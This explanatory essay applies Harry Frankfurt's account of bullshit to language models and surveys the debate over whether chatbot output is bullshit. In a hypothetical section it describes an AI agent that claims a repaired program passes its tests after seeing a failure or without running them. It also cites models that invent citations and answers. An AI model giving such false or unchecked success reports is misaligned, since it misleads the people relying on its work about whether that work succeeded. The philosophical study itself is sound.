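# Bullshit as indifference to truth, and whether unverified AI assertions are bullshit

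## What Frankfurt meant by bullshit

In philosophy, "bullshit" now means speech or text produced with indifference to whether it is true. The definition comes from Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023), an American moral philosopher who taught at Princeton. His essay first appeared in the journal *Raritan* in 1986. Princeton University Press published it as a very small book, *On Bullshit*, in 2005, and it reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

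After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several commentators claimed that the systems behind such chatbots are bullshitting, because they produce convincing text with no regard for the truth, as Fisher (2024) recounts. Other writers doubt that a machine without a mind can bullshit. A newer version of the question concerns AI systems that carry out a task and then report that it succeeded, sometimes without checking. Whether such a report is bullshit depends a good deal on what Frankfurt meant by the word.

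Frankfurt observed in *On Bullshit* that everyone knows there is a lot of bullshit about and most people trust themselves to spot it, so hardly anyone had asked what it is. He wanted to give a rough account of how bullshit differs from other things, especially lies. He warned that people use the word loosely, as a general term of abuse, and that any precise set of necessary and sufficient conditions would be somewhat arbitrary.

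### Lying

Philosophers have no single agreed definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. James Mahon, who wrote that entry, gives the two main conditions of the usual definition in *The Lie You Told May Actually be True*, in the magazine Open: the speaker must believe that the statement is false, and must intend the audience to believe that it is true.

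Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, give a homely case. Ben invites Jerry to dinner. Jerry would rather stay in and watch television, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother that night. Jerry believes the sentence is false and wants Ben to believe it, and that is all it takes. Neither condition requires the sentence to be false in fact. If Jerry's mother has secretly planned to turn up at seven with a casserole, he has told the truth by accident and has lied all the same. (Some accounts do require actual falsity, as Frankfurt mentions.)

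Many philosophers think a person can lie without hoping that anyone will believe the lie. A few think a liar need only lack the belief that the statement is true, and by that definition much bullshit could count as lying. Frankfurt kept to the stricter view that a liar must believe the statement is false.

Frankfurt added that a successful lie deceives its victim twice. If a man lies about how much money is in his pocket, his hearer ends up with one false belief about the money and another about what the man believes. Frankfurt began his account of bullshit with this second deception.

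### The orator, the dog and the bull session

The philosopher Max Black had already defined humbug, a politer word for roughly the same thing, as a deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that is often pretentious but falls short of lying. Frankfurt tests this definition on a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly of a great and blessed country whose founders had God's guidance. The orator would be lying only if he were trying to make the crowd believe things about American history that he himself thought false, and he isn't trying to change their beliefs about history at all. He wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep and humble feelings, so Black's definition fits him fairly well.

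Frankfurt still thinks it misses the central point, which he finds in a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out when he called on her. She croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like.

Frankfurt allows that Wittgenstein may have been joking, and grants that if he was serious he was absurdly intolerant (which, an essay in Prospect points out, would fit what his biographers record). Frankfurt is interested in the charge against Pascal. She gave a fairly specific description of how she felt without ever considering whether it was accurate. She didn't lie, since she did feel bad, and she didn't make a careless slip, as someone does who means to get a thing right but lets her attention wander. Her fault,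 in Frankfurt's phrase, is that she is "not even trying". She made the remark without believing it to be either true or false, and Frankfurt calls this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit.

This is a harsh verdict on a sick woman's figure of speech, and many readers will disagree with it. The example is useful because it is so minor. Pascal has nothing to sell and hardly anything to gain, so her lack of interest in accuracy is almost the only thing to object to.

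The bull session suggests that a lack of concern with truth is not enough by itself to make talk bullshit. In a bull session, people talk about religion, politics or sex, trying out opinions to hear how they sound and to see how others react. Nobody takes the speakers to be committed to what they say. Frankfurt grants that such talk resembles bullshit in being partly free of concern with truth. But it is not bullshit, because everyone present understands the arrangement and nobody pretends otherwise.

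Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt counts advertising, public relations and politics among the classic cases, and people in those trades use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word exactly right. The philosopher Kotzee contrasts the patriotic orator, who rehearses, with a student who has not prepared for an exam and fills the page carelessly. The orator takes great care over style but none over truth. Frankfurt says the bullshitter is still trying to get away with something, however polished the product.

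Frankfurt considers bullshit closer to bluffing than to lying. He cites some lines by Ezra Pound in which one man challenges another to name the books of the Bible and not to bullshit him. The challenger suspects empty talk and wants to hear the names themselves. On Frankfurt's account, bluffing is more a matter of fakery than of falsity, and a fake need not be worse than the real thing except in not being genuine. A counterfeit banknote, for example, may be an exact copy whose only fault is how it was made. Similarly, bullshit may be true, because a person who makes things up can happen to get them right.

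### What separates the bullshitter from the liar

Frankfurt claims that a person must think he knows the truth in order to lie, but not in order to bullshit. When Jerry lies to Ben about having dinner with his mother that evening, he must have a belief about where he will actually be. His story must also fit what Ben already knows, so it won't work if Ben has just driven her to the airport. Frankfurt describes a lie as an act with a sharp focus, which puts one falsehood at a particular point in a system of beliefs. A bullshitter can also make up the surrounding context as far as he needs to, and he doesn't have to know or even suppose anything about the facts.

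He also puts the difference in terms of reasons. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For the rare liar St Augustine described, who lies for the sheer pleasure of it, falsity is a reason to make the statement. For the bullshitter it is no reason either way. Frankfurt concluded from this that bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying, which is his best-known and most disputed claim.

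Lying and bullshitting differ in the speaker's relation to the truth, so a hearer often can't tell them apart from the words alone. During the British election campaign of December 2019, Boris Johnson told voters that he had an "oven ready" deal with the European Union. The deal took another year to finalise. Many people think he lied, but *When's Bullshit Genuine Bullshit* (2026), in the Dublin Review of Books, raises the possibility that he was bullshitting. He lied if he believed the deal was unfinished and wanted voters to think the opposite, but he was bullshitting, like the orator, if he picked a phrase voters would like and never asked himself whether it was accurate.

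Frankfurt thought some situations lead people to bullshit almost regardless of their character. He considered it unavoidable when people have to talk about matters they know too little about. This is common in public life, where others expect politicians and officials to have something to say on everything.

### Two claims and four conditions

Frankfurt makes two claims about the bullshitter. The negative claim is that he doesn't care whether what he says is true. The positive claim is that he misrepresents what he is doing, by pretending to convey the facts and hiding that their truth is of no central interest to him. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, finds the same two features in the essay and adds that both concern the speaker's mind, since he reads indifference as an attitude and holds that hiding it requires an intention to deceive. Others hold that a speaker who simply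 has no attitude to the truth also counts as indifferent.

Frankfurt calls indifference to truth the essence of bullshit, but later calls misrepresentation of oneself the bullshitter's only indispensable mark, and it is not entirely clear how the two claims fit together. In human speakers the two features usually occur together, because someone who asserts something in an ordinary tone implies that he is trying to get it right. If he has stopped trying but keeps the same tone, he misrepresents himself. Some of Frankfurt's examples, however, seem to have only the first feature. The bull session involves indifference without pretence, and Frankfurt excludes it. Pascal does not seem to be hiding anything, yet Frankfurt derives the essence of bullshit from her remark. A machine might well be indifferent to truth without misrepresenting itself, which is why later writers distinguish hard bullshit,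 which is intended to mislead the hearer about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is produced without that intention.

The philosopher Andreas Stokke has condensed Frankfurt's view into four conditions, which Fisher sets out. In slightly different words they are:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true or false.
2. She does not care what her audience believes.
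3. She means her audience to think that she is not bullshitting.
4. Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same statement.

Fisher gives the example of a politician who visits a town and declares that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he does not mind whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. His indifference to the truth is Frankfurt's negative claim, and his concern with seeming sincere is the positive one. The politician does not care what people believe about the town, and the orator does not care what they believe about the Founding Fathers, but both care very much what people believe about them as speakers.

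Frankfurt dropped the fourth condition in 2002, in a reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Returning to the example of advertisers, he presumed that they generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so what they say is bullshit. But they may also know something damaging about the product, and then they are lying as well. Stokke and Fallis make the same point with a variant of the orator, who tells the crowd how George Washington chopped down the cherry tree although she has researched his life and firmly believes the story is false. She is both lying and bullshitting, since she would tell the story whether or not it was true. Critics have also produced counterexamples to the other three conditions, and some have offered rival definitions of bullshit, such as speech without adequate evidence.

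"She would tell it anyway" can be made more exact. Stokke and Fallis explore the idea that a speaker is not guided by the truth when two conditionals both hold, for a statement *p* and the speaker's reasons *R*:

- if she believed that *p* is true, she would say *p* for reasons *R*;
- if she believed that *p* is false, she would say *p* for the same reasons *R*.

Both conditions are true of the orator, who wants to look patriotic whatever she thinks about the cherry tree. They are not both true of Jerry, at least if we fill in his story in the most natural way, so he is a liar but not a bullshitter. If he had really been due at his mother's, he would have said so because it was true, not to get out of Ben's dinner.

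### Four reports from an AI agent

Frankfurt was writing about people, so applying his idea to AI requires a few more terms. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces likely next words. Developers train it on vast quantities of text, from which it learns which words go together. Given "The dog barks at the", in Fisher's example, it might continue with "cat" or "postman", chosen partly by chance. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true, though it produces many true sentences because they are so common in the training text. Developers commonly add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a paper that applies Frankfurt's definition to language models, links this stage to greater indifference to truth. An agent is a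 language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools such as a file reader or a command line. For example, it might edit a file, run a command, receive the output as text and continue from there. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions and the information it received during the task. A success report is the agent's closing statement that it has done the task or that the result works.

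Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a broken program. The program comes with tests, which are automatic checks that run parts of it and compare the results with the right answers, and the agent can run them all with one command. It edits the code and reports, "Fixed, and all tests pass." Three different things could have happened before that report, and in a fourth case the agent words its report differently.

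- Case A: the agent ran the tests and saw a failure, and it reported success regardless.
- Case B: the agent never ran the tests, and it would have said the same whether or not they would have passed.
- Case C: the agent ran the tests and misread the result, taking a failure for a pass.
- Case D: the agent did not run the tests and says so, for instance with "I have changed the code but have not run the tests."

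Case A looks like a lie, provided that an agent can believe one thing and intend its reader to believe another. Case C looks like an honest mistake, because the agent checked but got the answer wrong. In case D, the agent makes no claim about the test results and makes clear what it skipped. Case B is an unchecked success report, meaning that the agent reports success without doing the check that would show whether the report is true. This case most resembles Frankfurt's examples, although philosophers dispute whether an agent can be indifferent in his sense, or misrepresent what it is up to.

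Someone who reads only the closing sentence cannot tell A, B and C apart. With the full transcript, a reader can identify B because it contains no test run. A and C are harder to tell apart, because both transcripts show a failed run followed by a claim of success, and the difference lies in how the agent interpreted the result. A single transcript also cannot show that the agent in case B would have said the same thing whether or not the repair worked. To establish that, someone would have to compare the agent's reports after good and bad repairs.

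The report in case B may also be true. The repair may be sound, and the tests might all pass if anyone ran them. But the person who asked for the work would have received the same confident report if the repair had failed. Because the report is equally likely either way, it is no evidence that the repair worked, and the person still has to run the tests to find out.

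## The case that language model output is bullshit

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made an early version of the case in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They objected to saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it gives a false answer, because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They thought "confabulation", the psychiatric term for unknowingly filling a gap in one's memory with a false recollection, was closer. But both words refer to a malfunction, and ChatGPT isn't malfunctioning when it puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion. Its makers designed it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its training text doesn't supply an answer. Bergstrom and Ogbunu acknowledged that bullshitting seems to require an intention, which a program may not have, but answered that the intention can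 be the designers', if they set out to impress or persuade users without taking care that the output is true.

Several other writers made the same charge in 2022 and 2023. In *Output first*, a talk about the debate, Wyatt lists seven authors or pairs of authors, but he credits Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, with setting off the present dispute. Their paper *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) supplied definitions and a proper argument.

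"ChatGPT is bullshit," a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, begins with how a chatbot builds text from likely next words. It argues that nothing in this procedure aims at describing the world, so false output is unsurprising. In one of its examples, a lawyer prepared a brief with ChatGPT and found that most of the cases it cited were not real. In another, researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject and got five references with non-existent titles and with database numbers that belonged to unrelated papers.

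### Why not "lie" or "hallucination"?

On the usual definition, which Hicks and colleagues adopt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. The invented court cases don't seem to fit this definition, because nothing suggests that ChatGPT had identified the real ones and withheld them. Willison uses the word anyway in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, because he thinks a blunt public warning matters more than the linguistics. He has a point about the urgency, but "lie" may lead people to look for a motive behind each falsehood.

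In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the three philosophers argue that "hallucination" is the wrong metaphor for ChatGPT's errors, and not only because the program has no eyes or ears. In their example, when Macbeth sees a dagger floating in front of him, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. On their view, ChatGPT has no generally reliable contact with the world that could fail in this way, and it produces true and false sentences by exactly the same process. They also reject "confabulation", which the journalist Benj Edwards had proposed, because it suggests that the program normally recalls facts and makes something up only to fill a gap.

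Many computer scientists still say "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) keeps the word but notes that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. Kalai and colleagues agree with the Glasgow philosophers that false output needs no special malfunction. They show mathematically that after the first stage of training, in which a model is fitted to a body of text, it should be expected to generate some errors even if the text contains none. Their simplest case is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model should be expected at that stage to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

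Others would rather split the category up using terms meant to be more precise, but one of these, "confabulation", now has two nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for wrong answers that persist whatever the seed.

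Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, expect a carefully chosen metaphor to help researchers and the public understand these systems better. Advocates of the term "bullshit" share that hope, but Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, think none of the metaphors helps, including bullshitting. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is itself the kind of anthropomorphic language that many of its advocates want to avoid.

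### The argument for soft bullshit

Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They divide it into hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit, which does not. Frankfurt's explicit account describes only the hard kind, but the broader definition has the advantage of covering some of his own examples, such as Marlboro advertisements with the message that smokers are as brave as cowboys. The advertisers hardly pretended to believe this, and people expect advertisements to mislead, so it is odd to say that they were hiding their agenda. If bullshit always required a hidden agenda, these advertisements might not count, even though Frankfurt thought they were indisputable examples. Hicks and colleagues add that talk produced without care for truth does the same damage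 whether or not the speaker is hiding anything. We can also call bullshit on someone without first working out which kind it is.

They then argue by cases that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they are not intentions to convey truths, because its developers built it to produce convincing text, not accurate text.
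4. So in either case it does not intend to convey truths, and is indifferent to whether what it produces is true.

An obvious objection to the third step is that ChatGPT gets a great deal right. Hicks and colleagues agree that it does. They explain that if people write true sentences more often than chance would produce them, true sentences will often be likely continuations of a text, so a program that produces likely continuations will produce some true sentences. Human bullshitters also say a fair amount that is true, which helps make their bullshit convincing.

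The argument is valid only if not intending to convey truths is enough for indifference. Anyone who reads indifference as an attitude, as Briciu does, will say that a program with no mind has no attitudes and so can't be indifferent in the relevant sense. The conclusion is also slightly too specific, because soft bullshit excludes an intention to mislead, and a ChatGPT that has intentions might be producing hard bullshit instead. If the cases work, they show that it produces either soft or hard bullshit, which is presumably why the paper's claim is that the output is "at minimum" soft bullshit.

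Another possible objection is that the argument would make rocks bullshitters, since they can't care about truth either. Hicks and colleagues agree that this would be absurd. Books aren't bullshitters either, though they can contain bullshit. ChatGPT, however, produces text itself and appears to make assertions independently of its users and designers. It is widely accepted that its sentences typically mean something, and someone who denies this can still talk about them as if they expressed claims, as we do with fiction. Its design also makes bullshit effective in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not. These differences seem to answer the objection, but the answer depends on the word "speaker" in the definition of bullshit, and whether ChatGPT is a speaker is part of the dispute.

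The charge of bullshit applies only to assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion should, so it makes no sense to condemn one for indifference to truth. Wyatt likewise takes "utterance" in the definition to mean assertion, because otherwise every question would be bullshit.

### The argument for hard bullshit

A hard bullshitter must intend to mislead as well as be indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues do not think ChatGPT has intentions in precisely the way humans do, but they suggest two looser senses in which it might.

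One argument appeals to function. On a common view, the heart's function is to pump blood because evolution favoured animals whose hearts pumped it. Some philosophers of mind similarly explain the aims of people and animals by what selection favoured. Developers refined ChatGPT in a process quite like artificial selection and, according to the argument, selected for success at imitating human speech. If this gives the program something like an intention, that intention is to come across as a normal conversation partner and does not include conveying facts.

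The other way uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants. We do this when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, without having to settle what is going on inside it. A description of this kind is good if it predicts well. According to the three philosophers, someone who credits ChatGPT with a desire to tell the truth will predict its behaviour badly. Someone who thinks it hallucinates will expect better answers once its inputs are fixed, but they thought such fixes had had little success. They argue that someone who credits it with the aims of a hard bullshitter will better predict when it is likely to go wrong.

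Either way, the deception is about the speaker, as it was with Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator. ChatGPT presents itself as having beliefs and an agenda, when in many cases it has no agenda.

This argument is weaker than the one for soft bullshit. ChatGPT readily identifies itself as an AI program, which is strange if it aims to pass for a person. It may still write in the tone of someone who has looked the matter up, which is arguably the more harmful pretence. The appeal to selection could also support the opposite conclusion. If selecting for human-like text gives a program the aim of seeming human, then selecting for accurate text should give it the aim of being accurate. Hicks and colleagues admit that the charge of hard bullshit depends on controversial views about mind and meaning, and they are much more confident in the charge of soft bullshit.

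### The bullshit machine

Suppose that ChatGPT has no intentions and isn't a hard bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues would still call it a *bullshit machine*, and the bullshitter is then the person who uses it. Their example is a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true but wants the reader to think that an interested and attentive person wrote it. (There are limits to his indifference. If he asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and got a recipe for Bakewell tarts, he would presumably try again.)

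People can bullshit with a pen, but nobody calls a pen a bullshit machine, because it writes nothing unless someone directs it. A thesaurus is a bit closer. If a student uses one to fill an essay with impressive words, we might call the essay bullshit, but we wouldn't call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. ChatGPT composes whole sentences that its user never thought of, so the three philosophers place it somewhere between a pen and a human bullshitter.

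The idea fits the student better than the lawyer with the invented cases. If the lawyer believed the citations were real, he was careless, but he wasn't indifferent to the truth or pretending. Any indifference must then lie in the program or in the people who built it, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu thought. The Glasgow philosophers similarly claim that there is an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line", whether or not the program has intentions, and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit.

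### True answers, and what the word is for

On this view, ChatGPT's true assertions are bullshit too. If it gives the right date for a battle, it does so by the same process that produces wrong dates in equally fluent prose. The term "hallucination" applies only to the failures, which suggests that the rest of the output is reliable. Hicks and colleagues want readers to be wary of all of it. Critics reply that if "bullshit" covers every answer, the term can't distinguish useful answers from useless ones.

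The three philosophers expect that replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" will have practical effects. Investors, policymakers and the public mostly rely on metaphors to decide how to treat these systems, since few of them know the technical details. In Scientific American, the philosophers say that "hallucination" misinforms people about how the technology works and encourages them to see a mind in it. They also worry that the word shifts blame away from users and programmers, and that it might lead engineers to the wrong fixes. Treating errors as misperceptions suggests connecting the chatbot to better sources. In their view this does not work very well, because the program uses a database to make its replies more convincing and may query it incorrectly or misinterpret the result.

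That claim about repairs has not held up well. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* reports a test of six chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions about cancer. Without access to outside sources, the chatbots hallucinated in about 40% of their answers. When they could draw on the website of a cancer information service, the GPT-4 version produced no hallucinations on the 31 questions the website covered, and the GPT-3.5 version produced two. Chatbots that drew on Google did almost as well on those questions, but on 31 questions the website did not cover, their hallucination rates rose to 19% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5. A good source evidently helps a great deal when it contains the answer. Even if the program is only producing convincing text, this is less worrying if the text is nearly always right.

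### What depends on the chatbots of 2023

The first half of the argument by cases applies to any language model that lacks intentions, however recent. The second half, like the argument from function and the claim about true answers, relies on a description of how developers built chatbots in 2023. According to that description, developers wanted human-like text and did nothing effective to make truth an aim of the system.

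The claim that nobody was designing for truth was contestable even then. A news report on the paper, carried by Nordot, pointed out that OpenAI had called improving factual accuracy "a significant focus" in a 2023 blog post. A company's stated aims don't show what its training achieved, but they make the claim harder to defend. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often use the later stages of training to reduce hallucinations, and list RLHF among the methods that have done so. They also think people make too much of next-word prediction, since human speakers produce one word at a time too.

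Another version of the case rests on what training rewards rather than on next-word prediction. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, counts an assertion as bullshit when the reward for impressing an audience governs it and the evidence does not, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". DeVilling argues that human raters in RLHF prefer full, confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. One commercial model, asked in October 2024 for the time in Tokyo, answered that it was 3:47 in the afternoon. The user had to challenge the answer before the model disclosed that it had no access to the current time. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the ratings contain no signal about truth, because raters can spot and penalise some errors. The evidence on RLHF is mixed, since *Machine Bullshit* associates it with more indifference to truth.

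Kalai and colleagues find a related incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise similar one that admits uncertainty. This explains a lot of the false answers that models give confidently. Such scoring doesn't quite amount to indifference to truth, because only true answers earn points, but it gives a model no more credit for admitting that it doesn't know than for answering wrongly.

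Models released since 2023 also invent things confidently. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test of 17 models on coding requests that couldn't be properly fulfilled, either because they were theoretically impossible or because they named something that doesn't exist. Confident fabrication was the most common form of hallucination for every model. The two oldest gave some warning in only 4% of their hallucinations, compared with 29% for the three models that hallucinated least.

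Tools make a bigger difference to the argument. Hicks and colleagues considered a chatbot that consults a database, and replied that it writes the query the same way it writes everything else and treats the result as more text to respond to. The same is true of an agent that runs tests on a program it has repaired. But the test output depends on whether the repair worked. If the agent's report depends on that output, the report is to some extent sensitive to the truth, however the model generates its words. An agent that never runs the tests gets no such output, so its report is much more like the answer about the time in Tokyo.

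## The case that language model output is not bullshit

Philosophers who deny that language models produce bullshit disagree about why. Some hold that a model doesn't say anything, so it can't speak with indifference to truth. Others hold that it does speak and tries to speak truly. A third group makes no claim about the machine's mind and objects that Hicks and colleagues have misunderstood what a chatbot is for, or have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Pantsar and Fabry object to the metaphor because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's mistakes. Some of these reasons would also excuse an agent that falsely reports success, while others would strengthen the case against it.

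### Is anyone speaking?

Bullshitting is something speakers do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning. They rely on two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those intentions and attitudes.

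If both are true, a model asserts nothing, and so it can neither lie nor bullshit.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an imagined example. Sita sees something in the window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that kind of bat. Her sentence is true as they understand it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what Sita meant by "bat" helps determine what she said, even though all her hearers understood her differently.

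They think the point holds even for sentences that aren't ambiguous like this one. Words are only sounds or marks, and people could have used them to mean anything. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain, so we also need the speaker's intention to settle which conventions she is following. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. She only needs to have the relevant concepts, and her thought has to explain her words, so a child can mean something without having any idea what meaning is.

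The second premise rests on how models process text. Software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each one a number. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this loses the information about which pieces carry meaning, and that the model has no information that its numbers stand for language, since the same kind of network can work on images, brain scans or proteins. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and says so because she believes it. On their account, the model stores only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

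Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument rests in part on the claim that the list of numbers encoding "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the list a model starts with. Later layers of the network add information from the surrounding words, so "bat" is encoded differently in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any set of numbers is open to countless interpretations, however finely it varies. But the same could be said of the nerve cells firing in Sita's brain, and they don't conclude that her sentences are meaningless.

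Other philosophers think that public convention gives words their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this view by Mandelkern and Linzen. In the example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has clearly said something false about Peano. She can refer to him despite knowing nothing else about him, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's training text also consists of words with a history of meaningful use, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this history is enough for the model's words to refer to things.

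Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a condition from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a very slight intention of this kind may be necessary, but they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

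Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, rely on causal history. They argue that ChatGPT learned from the written record of human history, which connects it to Plato much as books connect us to him. They also think sceptics argue in the wrong order. We knew that people could use "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of how, and every full theory is still controversial. They would rather start from the billions of exchanges in which people have found that ChatGPT understands their questions and answers them.

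These exchanges are weak evidence, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye would expect them too. If an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence, a passer-by will read it as one, even if she knows how it got there. She in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning*. On their view, we do the same with chatbots, and doing so is often useful. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the program replies that a bat can, a sensible reader assumes that "bat" means the animal and learns that some mammals can fly.

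It still seems odd to say that the chatbot's reply has no more meaning of its own than the ant's trail. Suppose an automatic announcement at a station reports that the 8.15 is running ten minutes late. Nobody intended to tell the passengers this, but the words have their ordinary English meaning, and they are false if the train is on time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that engineers chose those sentences and intended them to have that meaning. They say similarly that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson meant, whereas a language model composes sentences that nobody meant. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter to a passenger who misses the train because of the announcement.

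The no-speaker objection would excuse too much. If an agent's false report "Fixed, and all tests pass" means nothing, the agent that saw a failure hasn't lied and the agent that misread the result hasn't made a false statement. But then the agent in case D, which writes that it has not run the tests, hasn't admitted anything either, and the person reading these reports still has to decide which ones to rely on.

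The complaint also applies even if there is no speaker. Ersatz meaning is useful only if the words tend to appear when they are true as the reader interprets them. An agent that never runs the tests produces words its reader will take to mean that the tests pass, whether or not they would. Fisher avoids the objection in a similar way, by asking whether a system issues content without first assessing it for truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that "bullshitter" is the wrong name for such a system, but its reader has the same problem whatever the system is called.

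### What a chatbot is for

Gunkel and Coghlan, in their 2025 reply to Hicks and colleagues, agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit. They deny that everything a model produces is bullshit because of the process behind it. Wyatt sets out three reasons they give:

- Models that developers have trained further for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.
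- A human bullshitter could care about the truth and doesn't. It is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything.
- If everything a model produces is bullshit, the word can't separate good answers from bad ones.

Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a philosophical subject, and it lists five that don't exist. He then asks Claude to review a draft paper in the style of a hard-headed referee, and it identifies serious flaws he had missed. People would naturally call the first answer bullshit but not the second, whereas Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

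Gunkel and Coghlan therefore want to look for bullshit in faults of the output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic and shallowness. Wyatt turns this into a definition by calling an assertion bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A diner in a pompous French restaurant asks what a dish is, and the waiter tells him it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. The dish is sardines in oil. An experienced customer might have guessed this from the name, so the name tracks the truth to some extent. Cova still thinks it is bullshit because it promises much more than it delivers.

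This fits the way people use the word, but it ignores how the statement was made, and the only thing wrong with Frankfurt's counterfeit banknote is how it was made. If only the output matters, an agent that ran the tests and misread the result is no different from one that never ran them, because both gave the user a false report. If the second agent's report happens to be true, it may not count as bullshit at all. So Gunkel and Coghlan's approach wouldn't excuse a false success report, but it doesn't distinguish a careless report from an honest mistake.

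Wyatt grants that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer the first and third reasons. The second is harder to answer, because we don't usually accuse a thing of indifference if it could never have cared. Hicks and colleagues can reply that by indifference they mean only that nothing makes the output depend on the truth. This is coherent, but it loses most of the moral criticism that "bullshit" usually carries.

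Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, also begins with the moral criticism. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a short article for Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) argues that Frankfurt was worried about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth. He thinks the concept doesn't apply without such a motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether his lines are true, but he is hardly bullshitting, and Routledge thinks chatbots have no motive that threatens truth either.

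The actor does show that bullshit requires more than indifference to truth. The further requirement could be that the speaker is taken to be vouching for what he says, rather than that he has a motive. Nobody takes an actor, or the speakers in Frankfurt's bull session, to be vouching for what they say, but a chatbot's answer to a factual question looks like an ordinary assertion. Frankfurt's own example of Fania Pascal is also awkward for Routledge, since she had hardly any motive beyond saying how bad she felt.

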